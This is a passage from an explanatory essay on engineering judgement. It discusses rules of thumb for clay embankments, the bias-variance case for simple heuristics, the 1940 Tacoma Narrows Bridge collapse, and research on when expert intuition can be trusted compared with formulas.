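The rule assumes that the clay is equally strong at every depth and in every direction, that the contractor builds too fast for it to drain, and that the bank itself adds no strength. Some of these assumptions are cautious, because clay often gets stronger with depth, and building in stages gives it time to drain and harden. But a weak seam or an overestimate of the clay's strength makes the bank less safe than the rule predicts. If the testing device reads 3 kPa too high, the clay's true strength is 17 kPa, the failure height is 4.4 m, and the 3.4 m bank has a safety factor of about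 1.27.

### When less information predicts better

Both rules leave out information to save time, and it would be natural to suppose that they always pay for this in accuracy. They don't always. Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's predictions lie from the truth on average. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the engineer collected a different sample. Noise is scatter that no method can predict.

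Suppose a regional rule of thumb puts the strength of a certain clay at 22 kPa, while the true average at a new site is 20 kPa and single readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 6 kPa. An engineer wants to predict the next reading. The rule is 2 kPa out, so its expected squared error is 2² + 6², or 40. The average of three readings from the site has no bias, but it has a variance of 6²/3, so its expected squared error is 12 + 36, or 48. The engineer would do better to ignore the three readings and use the rule. The two methods tie at nine readings, and the average is slightly better at ten, with an error of 39.6. But if the rule were 6 kPa out, two readings would be enough to beat it, and an engineer at a new site doesn't know how far out the rule is.

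The same arithmetic explains a result that surprised statisticians in the 1970s. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, used three cues to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 psychology graduate students: a test score, earlier grades, and the selectivity of the student's college. A formula with weights fitted to half the students correlated at 0.38 with the ratings of the other half. A formula that weighted the cues equally correlated at 0.48, and the admissions committee's own judgements correlated at 0.19.

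The committee's figure is unreliable because it rests on only 23 students and the committee had already rejected the applicants it liked least, which tends to lower such a correlation. The comparison between the formulas matters more here. Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample, while equal weights have some bias but almost no variance. Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per cue before they reliably beat equal weights.

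Dawes thought experts were still needed, because somebody has to know which cues matter and in which direction. He thought they were good at this but bad at combining the cues afterwards. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, noted particular features, and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had noted did.

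The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues went further and ignored most of the cues as well. They called such methods fast and frugal heuristics, at a time when experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had made psychologists associate "heuristic" with error. One of them, take-the-best, chooses between two options by checking cues in order of how often each has been right and stopping at the first that favours one option. An engineer deciding which of two bridges to repair first might check whether either has a cracked main girder. If only one does, that bridge goes first. Otherwise, the engineer checks whether the river has washed out the ground around either one's foundations, and so on.

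Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe a test on 20 sets of real data, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The original 1999 study, by Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half:

| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
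|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression (fitted weights) | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying (equal weights) | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |

Regression was best at explaining data it had already used and worst at predicting new data. The differences on new data are small, though, and it is more impressive that take-the-best predicted so well with less than a third of the cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton concede that early tests were unfair to regression, because researchers tested fitted weights on new data but did not do the same for equal weights. The 1999 study corrected this. Gigerenzer and Brighton don't claim that simple rules always predict better. Earlier work suggested that tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict, when there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and when the cues overlap.

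Critics have pointed out that ordinary regression is a weak benchmark. Nick Chater and colleagues (2003) compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods at judging which of two cities is larger. Take-the-best did about as well as the others when there were few examples to learn from, but worse when there were many. Henry Brighton replied in 2006 that their tests had favoured the complex methods, and that take-the-best did better when every method was tested only on new data.

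Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), offer what seems the best account of the disagreement. They show mathematically that tallying and take-the-best are at one extreme of a range of methods, with ordinary regression at the other. Ignoring information can work better than using it badly, but the methods in between, which give uncertain information less weight instead of discarding it, did best in all their simulations. In the clay example, an engineer with three borings can likewise take a weighted average of the rule's 22 kPa and the site's own readings, and will usually do better than with either alone.

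Engineers often have many cues and few recorded failures to work from, and simple rules ought to do well in those conditions. But all these tests took their old and new data from the same source, and none trained a method on Chicago schools and then tried it on French ones. When conditions change, a rule's bias can grow without any sign of it in the rule's past record.

### Rules that engineers actually use

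Psychologists designed the rules used in the tests above. To find out what rules engineers use, Fillingim, Nwaeri and colleagues (2020), in *Design Heuristics*, interviewed ten people who plan early-stage space missions at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). They collected 101 heuristics in the form "in this situation, do this". Forty-five were about the spacecraft, such as choosing a power source according to where the mission is going, or estimating the electrical system's mass as a certain percentage of the total. Twenty-nine were about the mission as a whole, such as starting from an earlier design to reduce risk. The other 27 were about running the planning sessions, such as inviting eight to twelve people.

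Most of the rules came from the engineers' own experience, followed by colleagues and planning sessions. The engineers rated most of them "frequently reliable" and none "never reliable". They tended to rate the rules they used more often as more reliable, although the correlation was modest (0.31). Rules they rated as more reliable also tended to need less frequent updates (a correlation of −0.44). The rule for the electrical system's mass percentage, for instance, had low reliability and kept changing. The researchers suggest that costs and technology may change it, much as stronger steel changes the beam rule.

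These ratings are weak evidence of whether the rules work, because the engineers rated their own rules from memory and nobody compared the rules with mission outcomes. A rule that someone uses often may feel reliable because it is familiar. The list also depends on the method, since telephone interviews produced 12.6 rules per person and in-person interviews 7.6. The interviewers showed people sample rules first, which may have influenced their answers. In *Process Heuristics*, Fillingim, Shapiro and colleagues later added a focus group and document analysis to the interviews at JPL.

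In *A Comparison of the Types of Heuristics Used by Experts and Novices*, Dixon and Bucknor (2019) asked four professional engineers and four students to think aloud while they designed. Both groups used many heuristics. The students mostly used rules for making the design work better, while the professionals also used rules about its form. With only four people in each group, this difference is weak evidence at most.

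### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, collapsed in 1940 because its designer extended a good rule to a bridge it did not fit.

Nineteenth-century engineers knew that wind could wreck suspension bridges. It destroyed several, including the Niagara-Clifton Bridge in 1889. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, gave his decks extra stays and deep stiffening trusses, which are steel frameworks along the roadway. These worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about the wind.

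In the early twentieth century, suspension bridge engineers adopted deflection theory, which the Austrian engineer Josef Melan had developed and Leon Moisseiff had translated and applied in New York. The theory treats the cables and the deck as sharing the load. A lorry distorts the cables less when they already carry a great weight, so a long, heavy bridge needs less stiffening. Othmar Ammann relied on this when he left almost all the stiffening out of the George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931. The bridge, whose deck weighed about 46 tonnes per metre, behaved well.

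Griggs (2022), in *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, describes how the design of the Tacoma bridge changed. Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, proposed a conventional bridge with a truss 7.6 m deep, at a cost of $11 million. The federal agency funding it thought this too expensive, and the state hired Moisseiff, who replaced the truss with solid steel girders 2.4 m deep and lengthened the main span to 853 m. Funding came to $6.4 million. The span was 350 times the depth of the girders, compared with about 209 times for Moisseiff's recent Bronx-Whitestone Bridge. It was also 72 times the width, more than twice the ratio for the George Washington Bridge. The deck weighed less than 9 tonnes per metre.

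Three engineers who reviewed the plans in August 1938 wrote that they had not had time to check the stresses but had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They said the narrowness might seem excessive to people without experience of suspension bridges but "should give no concern". Their argument was a fair application of the theory. The bridge's own weight accounted for about six-sevenths of the pull in the cables, so traffic could not distort them much, and the only limit on narrowness was how far the deck could sway sideways before it frightened drivers. They believed the span could safely be even longer. Another reviewer, T. L. Condon, admitted that he wasn't qualified to check the design but recommended that the state consider widening the bridge. The state followed Moisseiff, over Eldridge's objections.

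The deck began to move in the wind during construction, and Moisseiff assured the contractors that this was not a problem. After the bridge opened in July 1940, drivers saw oncoming cars disappear behind the waves in the road. Moisseiff told the state that he had seen similar but smaller movements on two of his other bridges. Even Eldridge told a newspaper that there was no danger. He reasoned that the designers had allowed the main span to rise and fall 3 m or more with changes in temperature, so a bounce of 1.2 m was well within its capacity. That reasoning holds for a slow movement, but not for a rhythmic one that can build up.

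The state tried several remedies, including cables that tied the side spans to the ground but snapped in the first windstorm. Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, tested a 16 m model in a wind tunnel and recommended drilling holes in the girders or adding a rounded casing to deflect the wind. The state chose the casing and had ordered the steel by early November.

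On the morning of 7 November the wind rose from 61 to 68 kilometres an hour, which is strong but not exceptional. The deck was moving up and down 38 times a minute. At around ten o'clock it began to twist instead, 12 times a minute, tilting the roadway as much as 45 degrees each way. The three people on the bridge crawled to safety. Shortly after eleven, most of the main span fell into the water. Moisseiff said he was "completely at a loss to explain the collapse".

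Engineers still argue over the details of the Tacoma collapse, but *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, by the state transport department (WSDOT), attributes it mainly to torsional flutter. A band holding the north cable to the middle of the deck slipped, which let the deck twist. Wind broke into swirls as it hit the solid girders, and the deck's twisting changed the timing of the swirls so that the air pushed the deck in the direction it was already turning, making each twist larger than the last. The deck's own motion set the rhythm, so this was not resonance, in which an outside force happens to match a structure's natural rhythm, although many physics classes have taught it that way. An article in STRUCTURE magazine suggests that vague wording in the official report helped the resonance explanation to spread.

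*The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941), by Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff, found that Moisseiff had designed the bridge well against all the static forces engineers usually considered, including steady wind, but that rules for stiffness against static forces do not necessarily apply to moving ones. Koen judges engineers by the state of the art at the time, a standard that clears Moisseiff. Ammann later wrote that engineers must rely largely on judgement when a structure goes beyond past experience, and must accept that progress will involve some failures.

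Others thought the territory was not new. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, published a history of wind failures in suspension bridges and concluded that the difficulties "had simply been forgotten". There were also recent warnings, since several modern suspension bridges had moved in the wind before Tacoma opened. Ammann was not neutral, because he had led the trend towards lighter stiffening and had worked with Moisseiff on the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge. Finch seems to have the better case. Nobody in 1938 could have calculated flutter in a bridge deck, but an engineer who knew why Roebling used trusses had good reason to test a model before building.

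The replacement bridge, which is still in use, opened in 1950 with open trusses 10 m deep, a wider deck, and gratings in the roadway to let the wind through.

### A thirty-year cycle?

In 1977, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 structural accidents and found that Tacoma fitted a pattern, which Brady summarises in *The 30 year failure cycle*. They picked out major failures in five kinds of bridge: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and several box girder bridges (whose main beams are hollow steel boxes) around 1970. They argued that in each case the designers had provided the strength that accepted methods required, but had unwittingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". An effect that hardly mattered in early, smaller versions mattered a great deal in larger ones.

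A rule of thumb that works at one scale can fail at a larger one. Doubling every dimension of a beam makes it eight times as heavy. The bending moment from that weight increases sixteenfold, because the span has also doubled, but the cross-section's resistance to bending increases only eightfold. The stress from the beam's own weight therefore doubles. If a 10 m beam's own weight uses up 5% of its strength, the weight of a 160 m beam of the same proportions uses up 80%. An engineer whose experience with short beams had taught them to ignore the weight would make a serious error on the long one.

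The five failures came roughly 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker offered this pattern as a point for discussion and suggested that 30 years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next. Henry Petroski projected another failure for about 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs directly from towers on straight cables. Several cable-stayed bridges had shown unexpected vibrations, but no major failure followed. Petroski instead counted two footbridges as the predicted failure, the Passerelle Solférino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed under pedestrians in 1999 and 2000 but did not fall. When a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover magazine that it might still fit the pattern. He later excluded it because the cause was undersized connecting plates, not a new kind of behaviour.

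Five dates chosen from 143 accidents are weak evidence for a cycle, and a forecast is hard to prove wrong if a wobbling footbridge counts as fulfilling it. The account of how the failures happened is better supported, because Sibly and Walker found earlier warnings in all five cases. But they started from the collapses. Engineers have also stretched many designs a long way without a collapse, and unless those cases are counted, nobody can say how often a warning such as Tacoma's bouncing deck comes before a disaster. Petroski still considered the cable-stayed bridge the most likely type to fail around 2030.

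## Where does an expert's gut feeling come from?

Engineers can usually state the rules of thumb they use, but a gut feeling, such as the sense that an embankment is too steep, comes without a stated rule. Herbert Simon thought Polanyi had made discovery needlessly mysterious, and he did not think intuition was mysterious either. In 1992 he wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation calls up what the person has stored from similar cases, which supplies the answer.

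Simon thought an expert's hunch was as ordinary as recognising a friend's face. If he was right, experts should lose most of their advantage in situations unlike any they have met before. Psychologists first tested this on chess players.

### Chess positions and physics problems

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while choosing a move. Grandmasters didn't look much further ahead than good club players. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), grandmasters differed mainly in how quickly they picked out the promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones.

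William Chase and Simon followed this up in 1973 by testing a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position of about 25 pieces from a real game, then rebuilt it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, all three placed only three or four. The master could take in familiar groups of pieces at a glance, such as a castled king behind its pawns, but had no better memory in general. Chase and Simon estimated that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns. Learning 50,000 in ten years would mean learning about 14 a day.

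Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed further experiments in 1996 and found that strong players do remember random positions slightly better than weaker players, probably because a few familiar groups turn up by chance. In 2000 they raised the estimate of how many patterns a strong player knows to about 300,000. Nobody can count these patterns, so the figures are rough estimates from models of how people recall positions.

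Remembering a position is also different from choosing a good move. In 1982 Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds showed chess players semi-random positions. The stronger players recalled them no better than the weaker ones did, but found better moves when they had time to study the board. Chess skill therefore involves more than recognition, because strong players also reason better about positions they don't recognise.

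Engineers rarely meet the same arrangement twice, so experts need to recognise kinds of problem. Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser tested this ability in 1981 by asking eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to group problems that looked alike, such as those with a sloping plane or a spring. The doctoral students tended to group problems that the same principle would solve, so a block on a slope and a ball on a spring could go together under conservation of energy. However, Pamela Hardiman, Robert Dufresne and Jose Mestre found in 1989 that appearances sometimes swayed experts too, and that novices who sorted by principle were better at solving problems.

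Ball, Ormerod and Morley, in *Spontaneous Analogising in Engineering Design*, looked for the same difference in engineers. They gave eight company engineers, with 15 years' experience on average, and eight master's students an hour to design an automated car-rental kiosk while thinking aloud. The researchers then counted how often each person recognised a type of problem with a known kind of solution, and how often they drew on one specific earlier case:

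| Group | Recognised a type of problem, per hour | Recalled a specific case, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced engineers | 53.1 | 11.3 |
| Students | 16.5 | 29.4 |

One engineer had designed outdoor terminals before and went straight to weatherproofing, security and cabling. Another remembered a particular ticket machine with a rotary wheel for scrolling. The experienced engineers relied much more on types, as Simon's account would predict if people gradually merge individual cases into general ones. But only one person coded the transcripts, and the study did not measure whether the experienced engineers' designs were better.

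Helm, McCormick and Reyna offer a rival explanation in *Expert Decision making*. They argue that people store the exact details of a situation separately from its gist, or essential meaning, and that experts rely more on the gist. Cardiologists, for example, diagnose chest pain more accurately than general physicians while using less information. This account predicts that experience can make some errors worse. In a 1991 study, doctors' choices between surgery and medical treatment depended on whether researchers gave the odds as chances of survival or of death, while medical students' choices did not. The experts they discuss are doctors, judges and intelligence officers, so it is unclear whether engineers would also respond differently to "2% chance of collapse" and "98% chance of standing".

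### From recognition to a decision

Recognising a situation is only the start of deciding what to do about it. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make decisions. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) recounts that the first chief he interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions." The chief claimed to follow protocol, but nobody had written it down.

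Klein had expected fire commanders under pressure to compare perhaps two options. He and his colleagues interviewed 26 commanders, who averaged 23 years' experience, and examined 156 decision points in difficult fires. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986) reports signs that commanders had compared options at fewer than 12% of these points.

Klein called what the commanders did instead recognition-primed decision making. Suppose the embankment is half built when the engineer finds long cracks along the top and a bulge in the ground at its foot. The model would describe the engineer's decision like this:

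1. The engineer recognises the start of a slide. With that come a goal (stop the movement), cues to watch (whether the bulge is growing), expectations (survey pegs near the foot should be moving outwards) and a typical response (pile earth against the foot as a counterweight).
2. The engineer takes that response as the first option, without listing others.
3. The engineer imagines carrying it out. Lorries would have to bring the earth across the cracked top, and their weight could set off the slide.
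4. The engineer adjusts the plan and sends the lorries round by the field below. If that were impossible, the engineer would reject the plan and consider the next most typical response, such as removing earth from the top.
5. The engineer acts on the first option that seems workable, even if a better one might exist.

If the pegs have not moved, the engineer has probably misread the situation and has to look again. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein et al., 1993) describes a fire commander who made this kind of mistake. He found a fire in the laundry chute of a four-storey apartment building, saw no smoke outside, and concluded that it had just started. He sent crews to the first and second floors to get above it, but they reported that they were too late. When he then saw smoke coming from under the roof, he realised that the fire had reached the top floor, so he stopped trying to put it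 out and ordered a search of the building.

The model therefore combines a fast process with a slow one. An option comes to mind without effort, and the expert then deliberately imagines how it will play out, much as de Groot saw chess players follow a single line of play to look for flaws. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, reports a test of the fast process, in which the first moves that chess players of medium ability thought of were far better than chance.

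Klein and his colleagues went on to study other groups, including experienced design engineers who were not under time pressure:

| Group | Decision points | Handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Fire commanders, all decisions in difficult fires | 156 | 80% |
| Experienced fire commanders, non-routine decisions | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, non-routine decisions | 33 | 46% |
| Forest fire managers | 110 | 51% |
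| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |
| Tank platoon leaders | 55 | 42% |

The coding was strict, because any sign that someone had compared two options counted as analysis, even if they soon gave up the comparison. But the 60% for engineers represents only about 31 decisions. Klein concludes that people with less experience compare options more often, but the 12-point gap between novice and experienced fire commanders has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

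The tank platoon leaders were cadets in their first ten days of training, with very little experience to draw on, yet the researchers classed 42% of their decisions as recognition. Some cadets were probably just going with their first idea. An engineer who did the same would also score as an expert recogniser, so the 60% shows how often engineers skipped the comparison, but not how often they were right to. Linden Ball's earlier study of electronic engineers, *Cognitive processes in engineering design* (1994), likewise found that they concentrated on their first satisfactory solution.

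Klein concedes that the commanders may have compared options unconsciously or reported their thinking unreliably, but says the burden of proof is on those who believe they compared options. Klein (2008) also points out that several groups studying other professions independently reached similar conclusions. He accepts that comparing options is better for some decisions. For example, he thinks it would be a mistake to choose a nuclear waste site by taking the first one that seemed workable, though it would also be a mistake to compare features when an engine fails on take-off. Much engineering design is more like choosing a waste site, since engineers often have time, several parties disagree, and somebody must justify the choice.

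### Finding the cues

If a hunch comes from recognition, an interviewer may be able to find out what the engineer recognised. Asking directly seldom works. In *Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt describes experts who answer "I don't know how I do that", and others who make a valid decision and then give a spurious reason for it.

Klein and others developed cognitive task analysis methods to get round this. In one of them, the critical decision method, the interviewer goes through a single past incident several times. An interviewer talking to the lime kiln operator who thought his kiln didn't sound right would first ask for a particular occasion when the sound had worried him. They would then work out a timeline together and mark the points where he could have acted differently. On the next pass the interviewer would ask what he had heard, seen and expected at each point, and finally what a beginner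 would have missed and what the operator would have done if the noise had been different. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989) report using the method with structural engineers and design engineers as well as firefighters.

Its best-known success involved nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked them about specific babies and identified many cues, including some that nursing and medical publications had not yet described. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. For instance, infected adults usually run a fever, but an infected newborn's temperature may fall. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the cues, and Crandall and a colleague turned them into a training programme.

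This is good evidence that some knowledge that seems impossible to put into words just hasn't been described yet, and it gives new nurses something definite to look for. It is weaker evidence about how accurate the nurses were. Nurses at the second hospital used the same cues, but their agreement doesn't show how often healthy babies have those cues. Finding that out would take a record of every baby with the cues, including those who turned out to be well. Similarly, if the kiln operator said he had been listening for a low rumble, someone would still need to note each rumble and check what happened next.

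### Does expertise mean thinking less?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, thought that Simon had misunderstood experts by supposing that they store and look up patterns. In a 1980 report for the US Air Force, and then in *Mind over Machine* (1986), they described five stages of skill, which apply to engineers roughly like this:

| Stage | An engineer at that stage |
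|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules without regard to context |
| Advanced beginner | Notices features of real sites that the rules leave out |
| Competent | Chooses a plan and feels responsible for the result |
| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do |
| Expert | Sees what matters and what to do, usually without deliberating |

In one informal test, the chess master Julio Kaplan played a game with about five seconds for each move while adding up numbers read aloud at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that a strong player can choose good moves with little conscious calculation, but the test involved only one player, and he might have played better still without the adding.

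Gobet and Philippe Chassy object that there is little evidence for separate stages, and that the model neglects the slow, deliberate thinking that experts use on hard problems. De Groot's grandmasters worked through their moves when they had time. Ball's experienced engineers also went back to specific cases about 11 times an hour, apparently when part of the problem was unfamiliar. The five stages are more useful for describing how learning feels, and why a novice needs rules that an expert may ignore, than for explaining how experts think.

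Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) describes what skilled people do when recognition fails, which he called "reflection-in-action". A professional is surprised, sees the problem in a new way, tries something, and learns from the result while still doing the job. In one of his examples, product developers were trying to improve a new paintbrush whose synthetic bristles left a patchy finish. Several changes to the bristles had failed when one developer remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump. The team then looked at the spaces between the bristles, through which paint flows when the brush bends. Natural bristles bent in a gentle curve, while the synthetic ones bent sharply and choked the flow, so the developers tried to make the synthetic bristles bend more gradually.

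Schön's account fills a gap in Klein's model, which explains less about where a new way of seeing comes from when no familiar one fits. But Michael Eraut, who studied professional learning, argued in 1995 that Schön did not clearly separate reflecting during an action from stopping to think about it. People who have to act within seconds have little time to reflect, and if they stop to think for an afternoon, they are no longer reflecting in the middle of the action. Schön also chose cases in which talented people succeeded, and other developers may have had equally clever ideas about paintbrushes that failed.

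### What engineers report about their own intuition

For *Theory of Troubleshooting*, Starr and Storey (2025) interviewed 27 software developers, most with over a decade of experience, about how they find the cause of unexpected behaviour in a program. The researchers use "experiential intuition" to mean the sense of where to look that comes from matching a problem against past ones. One developer described it as "this problem smells like this". Developers said that it worked best in code they knew well, and that nobody had taught them how to troubleshoot.

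Intuition also misled some developers. One admitted to often "solving a problem that's not the one that you have" because the problem resembled earlier ones. Another had been worried about a new database, so they looked there first when the release went wrong. A colleague checked the program's logs and saw the cause immediately. Starr and Storey cite this as a case of intuition producing a good guess, but the developer had said, "This is something where I maybe went wrong", and it reads more like a wrong hunch.

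The main work on engineers more generally comes from Elif Miskioğlu, Kaela Martin and Adam Carberry. According to a summary of their research in Scientia, they first talked to engineers, nurses and business managers, who described intuition as a "sense of knowing". Confidence and a supportive workplace helped these people use their intuition, while fear of embarrassment and punitive employers held them back. The team then interviewed 17 engineering professionals for *Situating intuition in engineering practice* (Miskioğlu, Aaron and colleagues, 2023), which defines engineering intuition as an expert's ability to use past experience to subconsciously assess a solution or predict an outcome. In their framework, a constraint such as lack of time triggers the intuition, which the engineer notices as a physical sensation and may or may not act on. Signs of intuition include taking a big-picture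 view, checking whether an answer is reasonable, and predicting consequences.

This definition makes the accuracy of intuition hard to study. It counts only an expert's ability, so a hunch that turned out wrong might not qualify as intuition. Engineers can also show the marks of intuition through deliberate analysis, as when they check reasonableness by working out on paper whether a deflection is plausible.

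The team has since tried to observe intuition at work (Martin et al., 2026, *RFE*). They wanted to give every participant the same problem, but couldn't find one specific enough to trigger an engineer's intuition and broad enough for engineers from different fields. This difficulty is slight evidence for the recognition account, since a general talent for hunches would have shown up on any engineering problem. They now ask a mid-career engineer about a messy problem from work, turn it into a simulation, and give a new engineer or student 20 minutes to work through it. In the first five trials, the one newcomer on a similar career path approached the problem much as the experienced engineer had. The four students with little relevant background took longer to decide, and one abandoned the simulated project when new information about a supplier made it look riskier. Five trials are too few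 to show much, and the students may have been right to be cautious.

None of these studies can show how often engineers' gut feelings are correct. Starr and Storey did not observe anyone troubleshooting. People who recount an incident already know how it ended, which makes the early signs seem clearer than they were. Klein reports the psychologist Michael Doherty's objection that field methods describe decisions without evaluating their quality. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly choose their experts by reputation, but an engineer may have a good reputation among colleagues who share the same mistaken beliefs.

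Interviews also favour memorable cases. Suppose an engineer stops work on a hunch ten times a year and is right twice. After ten years the engineer has twenty stories in which a gut feeling saved the job, and eighty false alarms that few people remember. Two in ten might still be a good record if stopping costs little and the two failures would have been expensive. To find out how often the hunches are right, someone would have to write down each one before knowing how it turned out.

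## When can an expert's intuition be trusted?

When an engineer has to decide whether to act on a hunch and has no record of past ones, it helps to ask whether anyone could have learned to have good hunches about that kind of task. Kahneman and Klein recommended this in 2009, after working together for several years. They had expected to disagree on many points because they came from research traditions that seemed to contradict each other.

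### Two views of experts

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people at work, such as the fire commanders who acted on the first workable option. It took shape after the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake in 1988. The US Navy started a research programme on decisions under stress, and in 1989 about 30 researchers met to compare what they knew about firefighters, naval officers, nuclear plant controllers and highway engineers. They wanted to find out what experts notice and teach it to others.

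Researchers in Kahneman's tradition, known as heuristics and biases, look for errors in intuitive judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. After watching and interviewing them he felt that he knew each one, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. He was still confident in his next assessment, and he named this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity. In 1969 he and Amos Tversky asked trained researchers, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various studies. Those who relied on intuition chose badly, although they knew the relevant rules. An engineer who trusts ten borings too much makes a similar mistake.

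The two traditions also measure experts against different standards. Klein's colleagues usually compare a professional with the best people in the same field, identified by reputation. Kahneman's colleagues usually compare the professional with the best possible use of the same information, which is often a formula. An engineer could therefore outperform every colleague and still do worse than the formula. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against relying on reputation or good reasoning, since an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently without making accurate predictions. They count people as experts only if those people repeatedly outperform others.

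Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, suggested that researchers disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied different jobs. Those who found experts impressive had mostly looked at fields such as physics, while the others had mostly looked at people who predict human behaviour. His review found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Engineers are on neither list, although soil judges and test pilots do related work.

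### Valid cues, and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition needs valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. Both requirements follow from Simon's idea that intuition is recognition, because nobody can learn to recognise a pattern that doesn't exist or that they have rarely seen.

A building about to collapse in a fire probably gives early signs, so a fire commander can learn to recognise them. Public information about a company can't reliably predict changes in its share price, because if it could, traders would already have moved the price. Cues can be valid without being certain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill at spotting favourable bets still improves with practice.

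Learning the cues takes long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Weather forecasters forecast the chance of rain every day and find out within a day whether it rained. In one study, it rained 90% of the time when they had given a 90% chance. A fire commander with twenty years' experience of house fires has had no such practice with a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding.

Psychologists who follow Egon Brunswik put the same ideas into a formula:

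accuracy = predictability × knowledge × consistency

Accuracy is the correlation between someone's judgements and the outcomes. Predictability is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes, knowledge is how closely the person's own weighting of the cues matches the best one, and consistency is how steadily the person applies that weighting. (The full version has another term for skill that no weighted sum can capture.)

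Suppose an engineer predicts how long pumps will last from their vibration, temperature and age. If predictability is 0.6, knowledge 0.9 and consistency 0.7, accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.38. A formula that uses the engineer's own weights but applies them the same way every time has a consistency of 1, which raises accuracy to 0.54. If predictability were only 0.2, accuracy couldn't exceed 0.2 even with perfect knowledge and consistency.

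Lewis Goldberg demonstrated the effect of consistency in 1970. Twenty-nine clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and he built a formula to imitate each one. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

Feeling certain doesn't show that either condition holds. Intuitions from long practice and intuitions from a misleading shortcut feel the same to the person who has them. Confidence depends largely on whether the evidence is consistent, even if it is poor. An engineer who hears from three colleagues that the clay on a site is stiff may feel sure of it, although all three got this from the same old report.

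People are also poor at noticing what has influenced them. Kahneman and Klein estimate that if one group first considers whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group considers $30,000, the groups' estimates of the average will differ by about $35,000. Both groups will confidently deny that the first number affected them. An engineer who sees a client's budget before estimating the cost of a job could make the same mistake. The weather forecasters' confidence did match their results, but they had checked it against the weather day after day.

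### People against formulas

Where cues are weak, formulas tend to predict better than people. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with a mechanical method such as a formula. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in 65. On average, the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate. Their share of clear wins ranged from 33% to 47%, depending on the analysis. The ties are weak evidence for relying on experts, since a formula that matches an expert is usually cheaper.

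These results need not carry over to engineering. All the studies concerned human health and behaviour, such as throat infections, suicide attempts and job turnover, and the review excluded non-human outcomes such as the weather. Kahneman and Klein point out that most of the tasks were noisy or very complex, and that the formulas were often wrong too. Formulas did better because they picked up weak cues and used them consistently, and the studies did not show experts missing a strong cue that a formula had found. Many of an engineer's cues, such as a cracked weld or an overheated bearing, are stronger than the ones these formulas used because they follow physical laws.

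A prediction formula also needs a dependable list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases and conditions that won't soon change. An engineer choosing foundations for an unusual building has none of these except perhaps the list of variables. The engineer can calculate from soil mechanics instead, but the review contains no evidence about that kind of mechanical method.

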